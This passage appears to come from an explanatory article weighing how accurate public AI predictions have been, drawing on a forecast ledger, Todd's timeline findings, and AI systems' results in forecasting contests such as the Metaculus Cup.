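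AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard of the most publicized predictions about AI, seems to contradict Todd. Of the five predictions it had settled by August, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failures included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

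The two results are more compatible than they seem. Loud predictions are usually extreme, so a list of them will contain many failures even when most forecasters are too cautious. The ledger also marks a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd found that when company leaders promised something within six months, a good assumption was that it would take six to 18 months. In deciding whether to trust Hinton, it matters both that he was wrong about radiologists and that his forecast was about hospital jobs, which depend on much more than what AI can do.

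Eighteen months is a short test, and AI progressed unusually fast during it. The company leaders whose predictions were most accurate also have an interest in predicting rapid progress, so they might have been right this time for reasons that would mislead them in a slower period.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its own set of questions, and on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such contests closer to exhibition matches than strict tests. The writer adds that AI forecasters, like people, are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability. But they can do a week's human research in half an hour, which would let an ordinary reader check an alarming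 claim about the next year or two far more easily than before. Hindustan Times reports that Preseen is also trying to score news pundits by their past predictions.

Developers can improve these systems by giving them only the information that was available on some past date, asking them to predict what happened next, and repeating the test after each change. They can do this with thousands of elections, wars and company results, but they have no past cases of human extinction.
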